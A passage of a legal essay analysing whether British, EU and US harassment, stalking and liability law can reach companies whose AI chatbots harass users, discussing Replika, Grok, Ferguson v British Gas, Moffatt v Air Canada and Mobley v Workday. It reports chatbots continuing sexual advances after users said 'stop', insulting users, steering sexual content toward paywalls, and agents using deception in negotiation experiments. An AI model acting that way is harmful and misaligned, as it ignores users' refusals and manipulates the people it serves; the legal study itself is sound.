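The complaint is much weaker if the chatbot made a single advance and stopped when told to. In *Quality Solicitors CMHT v Mrs B Tunstall*, a tribunal had found that the remark "She is Polish but very nice" was harassment. The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that finding and held that no reasonable tribunal could have decided that this one remark had the required effect. A clumsy "I wish I could kiss you" from a chatbot is probably in the same category.

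However, the EHRC accepts that a serious one-off incident can be harassment, so one message can be enough. The solicitor Tang notes in *Being Harassed When Receiving Services?* that a single act can even create an "environment". But the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in Weeks v Newham College (2012) that the effects must last longer than the act itself. An unprompted explicit image or a graphic threat of rape could meet that standard, especially if the user then dreaded opening the app. It would be simpler to argue that the message violated the user's dignity, because that doesn't require lasting effects.

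The third change is to replace the advances with insults. Replika told one user "You're a failure", which is cruel but unrelated to any protected characteristic. Like the hairdresser's remarks about weight, the insult falls outside section 26, however hurtful it is or however often it is repeated. The result would be different if the chatbot had information that the user had long-term depression and called them a failure because they couldn't get out of bed, since that would relate to disability. Otherwise, the user has to turn to laws that don't depend on protected characteristics, such as the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, and those contain fault tests.

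| Facts | Likely result under section 26, if the conduct counts as Luka's |
|---|---|
| "Friend" setting, advances continue after "stop" | Strong complaint |
| Romantic setting, ordinary flirtation, no objection | Fails |
| Romantic setting, advances continue after "stop" | Nearly as strong as with the "friend" setting |
| One mild advance | Probably fails |
| One explicit image or graphic sexual threat | Could succeed |
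| Repeated insults unrelated to a protected characteristic | Fails |

### Does it hurt less from a machine?

A judge might still feel that a computer program cannot humiliate a sensible person. There is some experimental evidence on this, but it comes from situations rather different from talking to a companion chatbot.

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How Low Can You Go?*, had volunteers play an online ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. They told some volunteers that the other players were people and told others that a computer controlled the other players. Exclusion lowered self-esteem and sense of belonging in both groups, and the study found no reliable difference between the groups.

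Blame seems to depend on more than effect. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think of the algorithm as prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable.

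Neither set of experiments used sexual messages, and being left out of a game is only mildly unpleasant. But if the same pattern holds for harassment, a machine may hurt people about as much as a person would, while onlookers take it less seriously. That would be a problem for claimants, because whoever decides whether their reaction was reasonable is an onlooker. Section 26(4) concerns the effect of the conduct, not how wicked it was. A judge who reasons that the user can't have been harmed because the chatbot meant nothing by it has confused wickedness with effect.

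A better argument for treating a machine's words as less serious is that part of what hurts about an insult is learning that another person despises you, and you don't learn that from a chatbot. This is fairly persuasive for a stray slur, but less so for sexual advances that continue after a refusal, where much of the distress comes from being unable to make them stop. It also doesn't apply to the Replika users who thought a real person was watching them. And a company that sells a chatbot as a friend or partner is in a weak position to argue that nobody should take the chatbot's messages personally.

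### How other effect tests compare

Several other laws also look at effect, but they differ in how much intent they leave out.

| Law | Where it applies | What the conduct must do | What role intent still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 26, Britain | Work, services and some other settings | Violate dignity or create a hostile environment | Evidence of whether the effect was reasonable |
| EU equality directives | Work; also services, for race and sex | Usually, violate dignity and create a hostile environment | None in the definition |
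| ILO Convention 190 | The world of work | Cause harm, or be likely to | None in the definition |
| Title VII, United States | Employers with at least 15 staff | Be severe or pervasive enough to change working conditions | The harassment must be because of a protected trait |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, United States | Debt collectors | Have harassment, oppression or abuse as its natural consequence | An element of the ban on repeated calls; part of a defence |

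The EU's general definition requires conduct to violate dignity "and" create a hostile environment, where the British definition in section 26 has "or". Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Discrimination*, think that this makes harassment by AI harder to establish, and call a private conversation between one user and a chatbot a borderline case. They cite a 2009 German judgment, which held that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet did not create a hostile environment because it affected only a small part of the workplace.

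They answer first that conversation is the core of what a chatbot offers, so abuse in the chat is nothing like graffiti in a corner of the building. Their second answer is that a model that produces a demeaning statement once will probably produce it again for other people. They therefore want courts to presume repetition unless the company proves that the output was a freak event.

The presumption is sensible, because the company has the logs and the user doesn't. It would be less useful in Britain, where the hostile environment has to exist "for B", the person complaining. Messages to strangers do not obviously create one for that person, although a user who knows how the product behaves may reasonably expect more of the same. The argument also has a gap, because two of its main examples are statements against gay people and Muslims, and the EU directives cover sexual orientation and religion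 only at work. Some member states have extended the rules to services, but elsewhere gay and Muslim users may have no claim.

The "friend" complaint avoids most of this. For sexual harassment, the EU directive on goods and services refers to conduct that violates dignity, "in particular" when it creates a hostile environment, so a hostile environment is typical but not required. However, the directive excludes media and advertising content, and a chatbot company might argue that its output is media content.

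ILO Convention 190, a 2019 International Labour Organization treaty, has the broadest definition. It covers unacceptable behaviours and practices that "aim at, result in, or are likely to result in" harm, whether they happen once or repeatedly, and it expressly includes work-related communications through technology. Like the EU's general definition, it does not mention a harasser. But the convention places duties on the governments that ratify it, and a worker can't normally sue a company under it.

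Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on discrimination at work, only partly removes the need to prove intent. The employer need not have meant to create a hostile environment, but the harassment has to be because of race, sex or another protected trait. *Racial Epithets and Title VII Hostile Work Environment Claims* (Harpalani and Waggoner, 2026) discusses a recent appeal by two African American truck drivers whose supervisors had used a racial slur. A claimant can show the link to race with race-specific, derogatory words, or by comparing how the harasser treated people of different races. The appeal court was willing to infer that link from the slur, even though one of the supervisors was African American. It also considered the slurs together with threats and shouting, and noted that a single use of some slurs can be enough to create a hostile environment.

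Inferring the link from the words works well for AI systems, because a court can read a message without knowing anything about its author's mind. Sexual advances are harder to judge under Title VII. A chatbot that propositions men and women alike is not obviously doing so because of anyone's sex, and that could defeat the claim. Section 26 avoids this problem because it does not require a link to anyone's sex when the conduct is sexual. Title VII wouldn't cover the Replika complaint anyway, because Luka's users are not its employees.

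The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors to engage in conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse" any person. This general ban does not depend on the collector's intent. It also protects sensitive people more than British law does. In Jeter v Credit Bureau (1985), a federal appeals court held that judges should consider the effect on a consumer who is more susceptible to harassment than most. But the specific ban on repeated phone calls requires an intent to annoy, abuse or harass, and a collector can escape liability if the violation was an unintentional, genuine error that happened despite reasonable precautions. A firm that used an AI voice agent to chase debts would no doubt try this defence, and would have to show what precautions it had taken.

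The general definitions in section 26, the EU directives and Convention 190 do not require intent, and neither does the general ban on abusive debt collection. Title VII does not dispense with intent entirely.

### The person who engages in the conduct

Section 26 still requires A to be a person who "engages in unwanted conduct". People who think the Act fits AI tend to concentrate on the effect and leave the question of who acted until later. McGlynn and colleagues define chatbot-driven sexual harassment in words that closely follow section 26, except that "the chatbot generates" the unwanted conduct. Hacker and colleagues break the EU definition into four criteria (unwanted conduct, a protected characteristic, dignity and environment), none of which concerns who acted, and apply each to a piece of AI output. They discuss responsibility separately and propose that providers and deployers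 be jointly liable.

Wrigleys think the person can't wait. They doubt that an employer can be vicariously liable if no employee committed a wrong. They don't think the supplier is liable either, because supplying a tool is not the unwanted conduct. They suggest health and safety law may be a better fit.

Vicarious liability does need a wrongdoer. But section 29 also forbids the service provider itself to harass its users, and a company can be a "person" in law. A user could therefore argue that Luka harassed them directly, without identifying a guilty employee. The argument against holding the supplier liable is also weaker when the supplier runs the service, as Luka does, than when it sells software to another business and has no further involvement.

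The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) give some support for direct liability. In one of their examples, an employer who displays a topless calendar at work may be harassing employees who find it offensive. It doesn't matter that the calendar is not a person and has no intent, because displaying it is the employer's conduct. On this view, providing a chatbot is also the employer's conduct, even though the chatbot produces its own content.

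The comparison's weak point is that the employer could see the calendar before hanging it, whereas nobody at Luka saw the message before the user did. In the familiar examples under section 26, somebody chose the words or the picture and at most misjudged how others would take them. Dr Lorch intended to speak, though not to offend. Under the effect test, the target does not have to prove that the harasser meant to cause the effect, but it does not follow that there can be harassment when nobody decided to do the thing that caused it.

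The case therefore depends heavily on how the user describes the conduct. If the complaint is about a single message, Luka can reply that no person decided to send it. If it is about running a service that keeps making sexual advances to people who have refused them, people at Luka made the relevant decisions, including which model to use, how to tune it and whether to let it send selfies. A failure to deal with complaints might also count, but only if the failure related to a protected characteristic, and proving that could make motive relevant again.

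McGlynn and colleagues point out that English courts have considered a company's responsibility for automated messages in Ferguson v British Gas, though that case arose under the 1997 Act. How far a court would treat a chatbot's output as the company's own conduct is a question of attribution. For now, a user with a claim under section 26 would do better to complain about how Luka ran the "friend" setting than about any single message, and to use the messages as evidence of how that affected them.

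## Applying tests that require knowledge or intent

The Equality Act does not cover the user whom a chatbot merely insults, or the woman whose former friend built bots to impersonate her. In England and Wales, both can rely on the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which protects any individual, whatever the harasser's reason for choosing them. But they have to show that the person responsible knew, or should have known, that the conduct was harassment.

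### What the 1997 Act requires

The Act requires a course of conduct, which can include speech. If there is only one target, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions. A user who received ten advances in a single evening might struggle to show this, so messages from different days are stronger evidence. But a single publication on a prominent website can be enough, as McGlynn and colleagues point out, so one image that Grok posts publicly might qualify.

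The conduct must also amount to harassment, which includes alarming people or causing them distress. Because every breach of section 1 is a crime as well as a civil wrong, judges expect something fairly serious. In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009), Lord Justice Jacob described the threshold as "oppressive and unacceptable conduct" and accepted that everyone has to put up with some annoyance. In *Calland v Financial Conduct Authority* (2015), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim about one letter, one phone call and one email. A claim about two clumsy advances from a chatbot would probably fail, but one about a month of advances after the user had typed "stop" might succeed.

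The last requirement is that the person responsible "knows or ought to know" that the conduct is harassment. A defendant who honestly saw nothing wrong can still lose if a reasonable person would have considered the conduct harassment. The Act has a separate test for Scotland, where it is enough that the conduct would appear to a reasonable person to amount to harassment.

A successful claimant can recover damages for anxiety and financial loss, and can ask for an injunction. The defendant can avoid liability by showing that the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances.

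### Ferguson v British Gas

The most useful case on automated harassment involves Lisa Ferguson, who moved her account from British Gas to another supplier in May 2006. From that August, British Gas sent her bills she did not owe and letters threatening to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit reference agencies. This lasted about six months according to Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009), or eight according to Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment*. Ferguson telephoned and wrote repeatedly, including to the company's chairman, who did not reply, and she alerted the energy watchdog. Some employees apologised and promised that the letters would stop, but the letters kept coming.

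*All that gas* (Gold, 2009) reports that she sued British Gas for £10,000 in damages for distress and anxiety. The company asked the court to strike out the claim, meaning dismiss it without a trial, on the grounds that it was bound to fail. A High Court judge refused, and the company appealed with four arguments.

- The letters were not serious enough. Jacob thought it "strongly arguable" that they were.
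- Ferguson knew that she owed nothing, so the threats could not have harassed her. Jacob called this absurd, because victims of harassment almost always know that it is unjustified.
- A computer had produced the letters, so she should not have taken them as seriously as letters from a person. Jacob replied that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". He added that British Gas's system had at the very least allowed the letters to go out, and that a real person had to read them. Ferguson also could not tell whether the same system would go on to report her to a credit agency.
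- She had not identified a senior person who knew about the letters, or a guilty employee for whom the company was vicariously liable. The court's provisional answer was that she did not need to.

British Gas based its last argument on earlier cases about the "directing mind" of a company. Collins's *Rage against the machine* explains that those cases concerned a statute that gave a defence to businesses that had taken precautions. The 1997 Act has no such defence. According to *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a case note by the barristers' chambers 5RB, the judges noted that the Act has no defence for "accidental" harassment either. They saw no policy reason to excuse a large corporation for conduct that would be harassment if an individual did it.

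In their provisional view, a company knows what its employees know, even if top management has never heard of the case. Once the target has shown what passed between the target and the company, the company has to explain what it knew. If nobody can prove that the company actually knew, it is enough that it ought to have known. The court asks whether a reasonable person who knew about all the letters and complaints would call the company's conduct harassment. The company's excuses for the muddle are irrelevant to that question.

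People sometimes cite *Ferguson* for more than it decided. The Court of Appeal refused to strike out the claim, so Ferguson was entitled to a trial. It did not find that British Gas had harassed her, and its views on corporate knowledge were only preliminary because the parties had not fully argued the point. British Gas then settled for an undisclosed sum, so the case never went to trial.

### From form letters to a language model

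Jacob's remark about programmers does not apply neatly to a chatbot. People at British Gas wrote the threat about the credit agency and decided when the computer should send it. The "real people" at Luka chose a model, tuned it and set up a persona, but they did not write the advances that Replika's users received.

But much of his reasoning doesn't depend on who chose the words. Luka's system also allowed the messages to go out, and a real person had to read them. There is no sign that anyone at British Gas decided to threaten a former customer who owed nothing. The letters resulted from a malfunction, and the court still thought she had an arguable case.

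It is harder to establish what information the company had. British Gas's employees had read and answered Ferguson's complaints. The Replika user typed "stop" to a chatbot, and perhaps no employee ever saw it. The user's best argument is that the refusal reached Luka's service, and that if Luka stores the conversation, it possesses the information whether or not anyone reads it. Otherwise a company could protect itself by making sure that no human read what its customers wrote.

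Software can scan millions of conversations that a company's staff could not read, and Luka's filter already sorts messages into categories. This weakens any objection from Luka that holding it responsible would amount to liability without fault. The objection is much stronger from a developer whose model someone has downloaded and runs at home, because the developer never receives those conversations.

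McGlynn and colleagues call *Ferguson* "potentially analogous" and expect the company's knowledge to be hard to prove. That seems right for a user who complained only to the chatbot, but it is probably too pessimistic for one who wrote to customer support and got an apology, because that user is in almost the same position as Ferguson.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement offers little help, because harassment is not among the subjects listed in 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*. The closest subject it covers is deceit, the tort of knowingly or recklessly making a false statement for someone to rely on. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce suggests that people are liable for an AI-generated statement only if they knew enough about its "parameters" and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless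 about whether it was true. If judges treated harassment similarly, a company would need to know what kind of message its chatbot sends, but not the exact words.

### Why criminal law fits badly

Criminal law works reasonably well when a person uses a chatbot to harass somebody. The 1997 Act lists publishing material that purports to come from the target as an example of conduct associated with stalking. This fairly describes bots that impersonate a woman and invite men to her house. The maximum sentence is ten years if stalking causes fear of violence on at least two occasions, or distress serious enough to disrupt daily life.

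A company that knowingly helps a user commit a crime can be guilty as an accessory. When the system initiates the harassment, no user has committed a crime, so the company would have to be the main offender. A prosecutor can't hold the company liable by treating the chatbot as a guilty employee, because the chatbot has no guilty mind and criminal law rarely convicts one person for another's offence.

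Until recently, to convict a company, a prosecutor usually had to prove that someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" had personally committed the offence. This made small companies easier to convict than large ones, where top managers are further from daily operations. McGlynn and colleagues describe this rule, which still applied to most offences when they wrote in March 2026.

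Parliament has since relaxed the rule for holding companies criminally liable. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that section 250 of the Act extends to all offences a test that previously covered only certain economic crimes. A company is now guilty if a "senior manager" commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their role rather than their title. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the definition is likely to include anyone with a significant part in decisions about how a substantial part of the business is run. The section came into force on 29 June 2026 and can cover conduct entirely abroad, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026) points out that good compliance procedures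 are no defence.

A head of product could well be a senior manager under this test, but she must still commit the offence. For harassment under the 1997 Act, it is hard to show that she pursued a course of conduct against the user when all she did was approve a model or ignore a report. The mental element is easier to prove, because it is enough that she ought to have known that the conduct was harassment. If one manager approved the model and another read the complaints, it may be impossible to convict the company through either of them.

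The wording of other offences excludes chatbots more directly. Most child sexual offences in England require a defendant "aged 18 or over", which does not describe a program or, in any natural sense, a company. The offence of controlling or coercive behaviour covers much of what manipulative companion chatbots do, such as isolating someone from friends, but it applies only between people who are "personally connected". McGlynn and colleagues doubt that the law treats, or should treat, a relationship with a chatbot as an intimate personal relationship.

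A proposed crime of dangerous deployment would apply to companies that release a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like the offence of dangerous driving, it would punish creating a risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the company wanted a particular message sent. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also favour offences of this kind for high-risk uses, but warn that broad ones could discourage innovation. The proposed crime targets serious physical or psychological harm, so it might not cover a case in which a user was merely disgusted.

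### Stalking and threats in American law

The federal stalking statute is stricter than the 1997 Act. It requires both intent and a course of conduct that causes, or would be expected to cause, substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. A man who builds bots to torment a former friend has the required intent, but it is hard to identify anyone who has it when a chatbot makes advances that nobody at the company wanted.

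The Supreme Court requires proof of recklessness to convict someone of making threats. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he had never met, creating new accounts when she blocked him. The Colorado courts convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution also had to show that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his messages as threats of violence.

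Justice Kagan explained that people may hold back lawful speech for fear of misjudging what the law allows. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that this fear cannot deter a program from speaking, so there is no reason to give its output the same protection.

*Counterman* would not cover most of the Replika complaints, since a sexual advance is not normally a threat of violence. It would matter if a bot told someone it was coming to hurt them. A prosecutor who charged the company would have to show that someone there knew of the risk and ignored it. General awareness that language models sometimes produce nasty text would be weak evidence of that, but a test report showing repeated death threats would be much stronger.

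### Distress inflicted on purpose

People can also sue over the deliberate infliction of distress, without having to prove a course of conduct. The leading English case is Rhodes v OPO (2015), in which the pianist James Rhodes's former wife tried to protect their son by stopping publication of a memoir that described the sexual abuse Rhodes suffered as a child. The Supreme Court allowed publication. It held that the claimant must prove that the defendant intended to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress, and that recklessness is not enough. The claimant must also have suffered physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

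The court also held that a defendant can't be treated as having intended something merely because it was likely. But a judge can infer actual intent from the facts. In a later case about child grooming, the High Court was willing to do so where the consequences were so obvious that the perpetrator "cannot realistically say that those consequences were unintended". McGlynn and colleagues think this reasoning could apply to a company that knowingly releases a chatbot that undresses women unprompted.

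That example is convincing because almost nobody wants a stranger to receive a fake nude of them. Flirtation is a harder case, because a groomer is dealing with a particular child, while Luka had millions of users, many of whom wanted a romantic chatbot. Some users were obviously going to be upset, but that doesn't show that Luka meant to upset them.

American law is easier on the claimant because recklessness is enough, and severe distress can be enough without a psychiatric diagnosis. But the conduct has to be "extreme and outrageous". A single unwanted advance would not usually meet that standard, though sending sexual messages to a child who had asked for them to stop quite possibly would.

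### Doing without a guilty mind

All these tests were made for human beings. Applied literally, a law that requires intent may leave no one liable if the program has no state of mind and nobody at the company knew about the message. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to avoid this result.

Yale professors Ayres and Balkin want the law to judge AI programs by objective standards. They compare a program to an agent that has no intentions but creates risks on someone's behalf. Courts would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law requires proof that a human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead be judged on whether they took reasonable care. Their main reason is that a company should not be able to reduce its legal duties by replacing a human with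 software. This argument is attractive in a case like Replika's, because a company whose staff sent the same messages by hand could not successfully plead ignorance.

But people, not the program, pay the damages or go to prison, and rules about intent exist to protect their liberty. Companies worried about liability might also block lawful conversations that adults want. Ayres and Balkin anticipate a version of this point, and answer that the law does not protect a deliberate libel just because readers would enjoy it. But the speaker in their example is already culpable, and their proposal would stop requiring culpability. The proposal is therefore much easier to accept for civil damages than for crimes.

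Gervais and Nay would keep the concept of intent but use it more flexibly. They argue that intent has always been a legal tool for assigning responsibility. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds either. Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI can have intentions, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since both pairs would sometimes treat the program's conduct as intentional and would always hold a human or a company liable.

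They also regard harm as the design working successfully if a company builds a chatbot to maximise the time people spend on it and the chatbot does so by exploiting lonely users. For crimes, they look to the decision to release the system. In their experiments, AI agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated obstacles and used deception in negotiations. They do not claim that this proves machine intent, but they think it makes it harder for a company to say that it did not know what such systems do. A company that deliberately avoids testing its product might also be guilty of wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge.

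Others make similar arguments about foresight. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that in 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within a day of launch because it was producing Nazi propaganda. Later developers can hardly call such failures unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the exact path to the harm was new.

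The objection is that foreseeing a result is different from intending it. Car makers foresee fatal crashes but do not intend them. American tort law does treat people as intending a result that they know is substantially certain, and a chatbot with millions of users is nearly certain to upset someone. But the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, recommends limiting that rule to harm to a particular victim or a small group, because otherwise every large manufacturer would be an intentional wrongdoer.

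Foresight is better evidence of intent when the company profited from the conduct itself. In 93 of the Replika reviews, users described sexual content that led to a paywall. If internal documents showed that Luka had planned this sequence for people on the "friend" setting, a court could infer that Luka intended the advances. The claimant would still have to show that Luka intended the distress, or knew that distress was practically certain.

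Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that most of these cases depend on how specific the company's knowledge has to be. Every AI company knows that its model might defame somebody, but very few know that it is about to accuse a particular man of robbery. American courts have often required specific knowledge in libel and copyright cases, and if they do the same here, companies will usually win.

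Requiring proof of knowledge also gives companies a reason not to look for their models' failures, because a developer that studies failures and trains against them creates evidence that it knew about them. Henderson and colleagues would therefore drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI-generated defamation. A company would be liable only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing the risk, and companies that complied with agreed best practices would have a safe harbour from liability.

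For harassment, the weakness of a safe harbour based on standard industry practices is that those practices may be inadequate. McGlynn and colleagues found no mention of a mechanism for detecting withdrawn consent in the public documents of either Luka or OpenAI. If that is normal in the industry, the safe harbour would protect companies from liability for the failure that users complain about. Someone outside the industry would have to set the standard.

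### Before the first complaint and after the eight-hundredth

Under any of these tests, a complaint strengthens the next person's case. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought it important that Ferguson had told British Gas many times that she disputed the debt. The company behind a companion app can learn of a problem from a user's own refusals, which show that this person did not want the messages, and from other people's complaints, which show that the product tends to ignore refusals.

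If Luka had received no complaints when Replika made its first unwanted advance, it would have had less reason to know of the problem then than after the 800 complaints that Namvarpour and colleagues found. Those complaints were reviews on the app's own Google Play Store page, so Luka could hardly claim that they were hidden from it.

| State of mind required | Before the first complaint | After the eight-hundredth |
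|---|---|---|
| "Ought to know" (1997 Act) | Weak, unless the user's refusals in the chat count as information Luka had | Fairly strong, if the advances were persistent enough |
| Recklessness (American distress claims) | Weak, unless Luka's own tests had revealed the problem | Arguable, if staff read the complaints and changed nothing; the conduct must still be outrageous |
| Intent (federal stalking law, *Rhodes*) | Fails | Probably still fails without evidence that someone wanted the distress |

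The content of the reviews matters more than their number. Of the 800 reviews, 177 described sexual behaviour that continued after the user objected, which is a specific fault that an engineer could look for. Luka would have learned little from 800 reviews saying only that the app was creepy. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a company may be liable if it knows that its software regularly produces a particular false statement and does nothing. A chatbot that regularly carries on after a user says "stop" is a close parallel, even though the company can't predict which user will be affected next.

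The company's response to complaints also matters. When Luka restricted erotic roleplay in early 2023, it showed that it had been able to act, and a user with a complaint from 2022 could rely on that. Henderson and colleagues think a good-faith effort to remove harmful speech should not increase a company's liability. That is sensible for the fix itself, but what the company already knew while the messages were still going out remains relevant.

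A target can ask for an injunction under the 1997 Act. If a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from sending sexual messages to a named user, it would be very difficult for the company to argue that nobody there knew about them. If the messages continue, the company commits a crime unless it has a reasonable excuse.

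## Deciding whose conduct it was and sharing the loss

Every court order, including an injunction, has to name somebody. For the user who chose "friend", the obvious one to name is Luka, but the court still needs a legal reason to treat the chatbot's messages as Luka's conduct. When several companies are involved in one system, the court needs such a reason for each of them.

Lawyers have five main grounds for holding someone responsible for an AI system's conduct: the system was somebody's tool, its output was the company's own statement, one business was acting as another's agent, an employer answers for its employee, or the defendant owed a duty it could not delegate. Courts developed these grounds for human beings, and each fits some AI cases better than others. In English law, the fullest guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement, which Lavy and colleagues drafted. It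 is not binding, and because it leaves out deliberate harm, it is more useful for unwanted advances from a chatbot than for a stalker who builds bots.

### The system as a tool

When a person decides what a message should do and has a program write or send it, the message is that person's conduct. This clearly covers the former friend who built bots to impersonate a woman, even though the bots chose many of the words. People can also adopt a program's output afterwards, as when an employee reads an AI-drafted letter and sends it.

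The condition is that a human made the decision that matters. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the defamation claim that followed. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that the journalist remained the decision-maker, having chosen the prompt and judged the answer. The court did not rule on that ground, but Chang's theory makes a usable test.

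Harassment that the system starts does not meet the test, because the user who typed "stop" was not using Replika to harass themselves. The test also works poorly when Grok adds sexual details nobody requested, since the user decided on the picture but not the additions.

Calling a system the user's tool tends to relieve the companies behind it of responsibility. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some knives will be used in violent crimes. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison because misused AI can do much more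 widespread damage.

A simpler objection to the knife comparison, in harassment cases, is that a platform can delete a character it hosts within seconds, while a manufacturer can't take back a knife. If the impersonated woman had complained and the platform had left the bots running, she could reasonably have argued that it should have deleted them to prevent further misuse.

### The output as the company's own statement

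Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund within the 90 days, but the airline refused it, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

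In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

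People often cite this decision, but it is weak authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to consider whether a language model differs from a set of canned replies. Steve Hedley of University College Cork, in an email exchange with Low (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The tribunal also found that the airline had been careless, so it did not hold that a company is liable for whatever its chatbot says.

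The taskforce reaches a similar position for England by asking how the company presented the chatbot. A&O Shearman reports that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presented it as speaking with the company's authority. The developer of the underlying model would probably not be making any statement to the chatbot's users. Disclaimers therefore matter, and *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) advises companies to say that the chatbot is AI, that it may be wrong and that its views are not the company's.

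Luka could try to use this approach in its defence, since Replika speaks as a character and Luka never claimed that the character spoke for the company. But authority matters in cases about false statements because the claimant relied on the company's word. A harassed user is complaining that the service kept sending them sexual messages, which doesn't depend on their having relied on anything. Rivers's cruder point, that the chatbot is part of what the company offers the public, fits that complaint better. Disclaimers should also count for less, because a warning that the chatbot may be inaccurate gives users a reason to double-check a fare but doesn't make an unwanted advance any more welcome.

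Defamation is the nearest comparison for public attacks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce asks whether a party "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to have done so if it reviews the output before publication, or deliberately uses AI to publish to the public as part of its business. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that even a model's developer might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to stop further publication. If courts applied this test to harassing posts, a company could not avoid responsibility merely by arranging for nobody to review them before publication.

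### One company as another's agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The word means something different in "AI agent", which makes the leading American case, Mobley v. Workday, easy to misread. The alleged agent in that case is Workday, a software company, and nobody has asked the court to treat the software itself as a legal agent.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. He got none of them, and the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

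| Date | What the court did |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the claim, but let Mobley amend it |
| July 2024 | Dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination; allowed claims of disparate impact (a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose) on the agency theory |
| May 2025 | Provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action on age discrimination |
| June 2026 | Allowed claims under California law; dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants |
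| July 2026 | Refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims |

Workday has disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period the collective action covers, but no court has decided whether the software discriminated. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the parties were still exchanging evidence when the judge refused the appeal.

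In the American Law Institute's summary of the law, agency requires that the principal and the agent both agree to the arrangement, that the agent acts on the principal's behalf, and that the agent is subject to the principal's control. Control is the difficult element, because an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if rarely used, and that employers keep that right because they can reconfigure features, audit results, override a rejection or cancel the contract.

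This argument is too broad on its own, because it would also apply to a spreadsheet subscription, which customers can reconfigure or cancel. Judge Rita Lin drew a more useful distinction. An employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty has used a tool, whereas Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some people and rejecting others.

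The reasoning could extend to harassment at work. Suppose an employer lets a vendor's chatbot supervise its warehouse staff, and the chatbot makes sexual remarks to them. Supervision is normally the employer's job, so a worker could argue that the vendor is the employer's agent and sue both. The argument is stronger in California, where regulations that took effect in October 2025 define an agent to include anyone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer", even through an automated system. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court in the June 2026 ruling also explained that an agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discriminatory conduct, and rejected Workday's argument that it cannot be liable if its customer is not.

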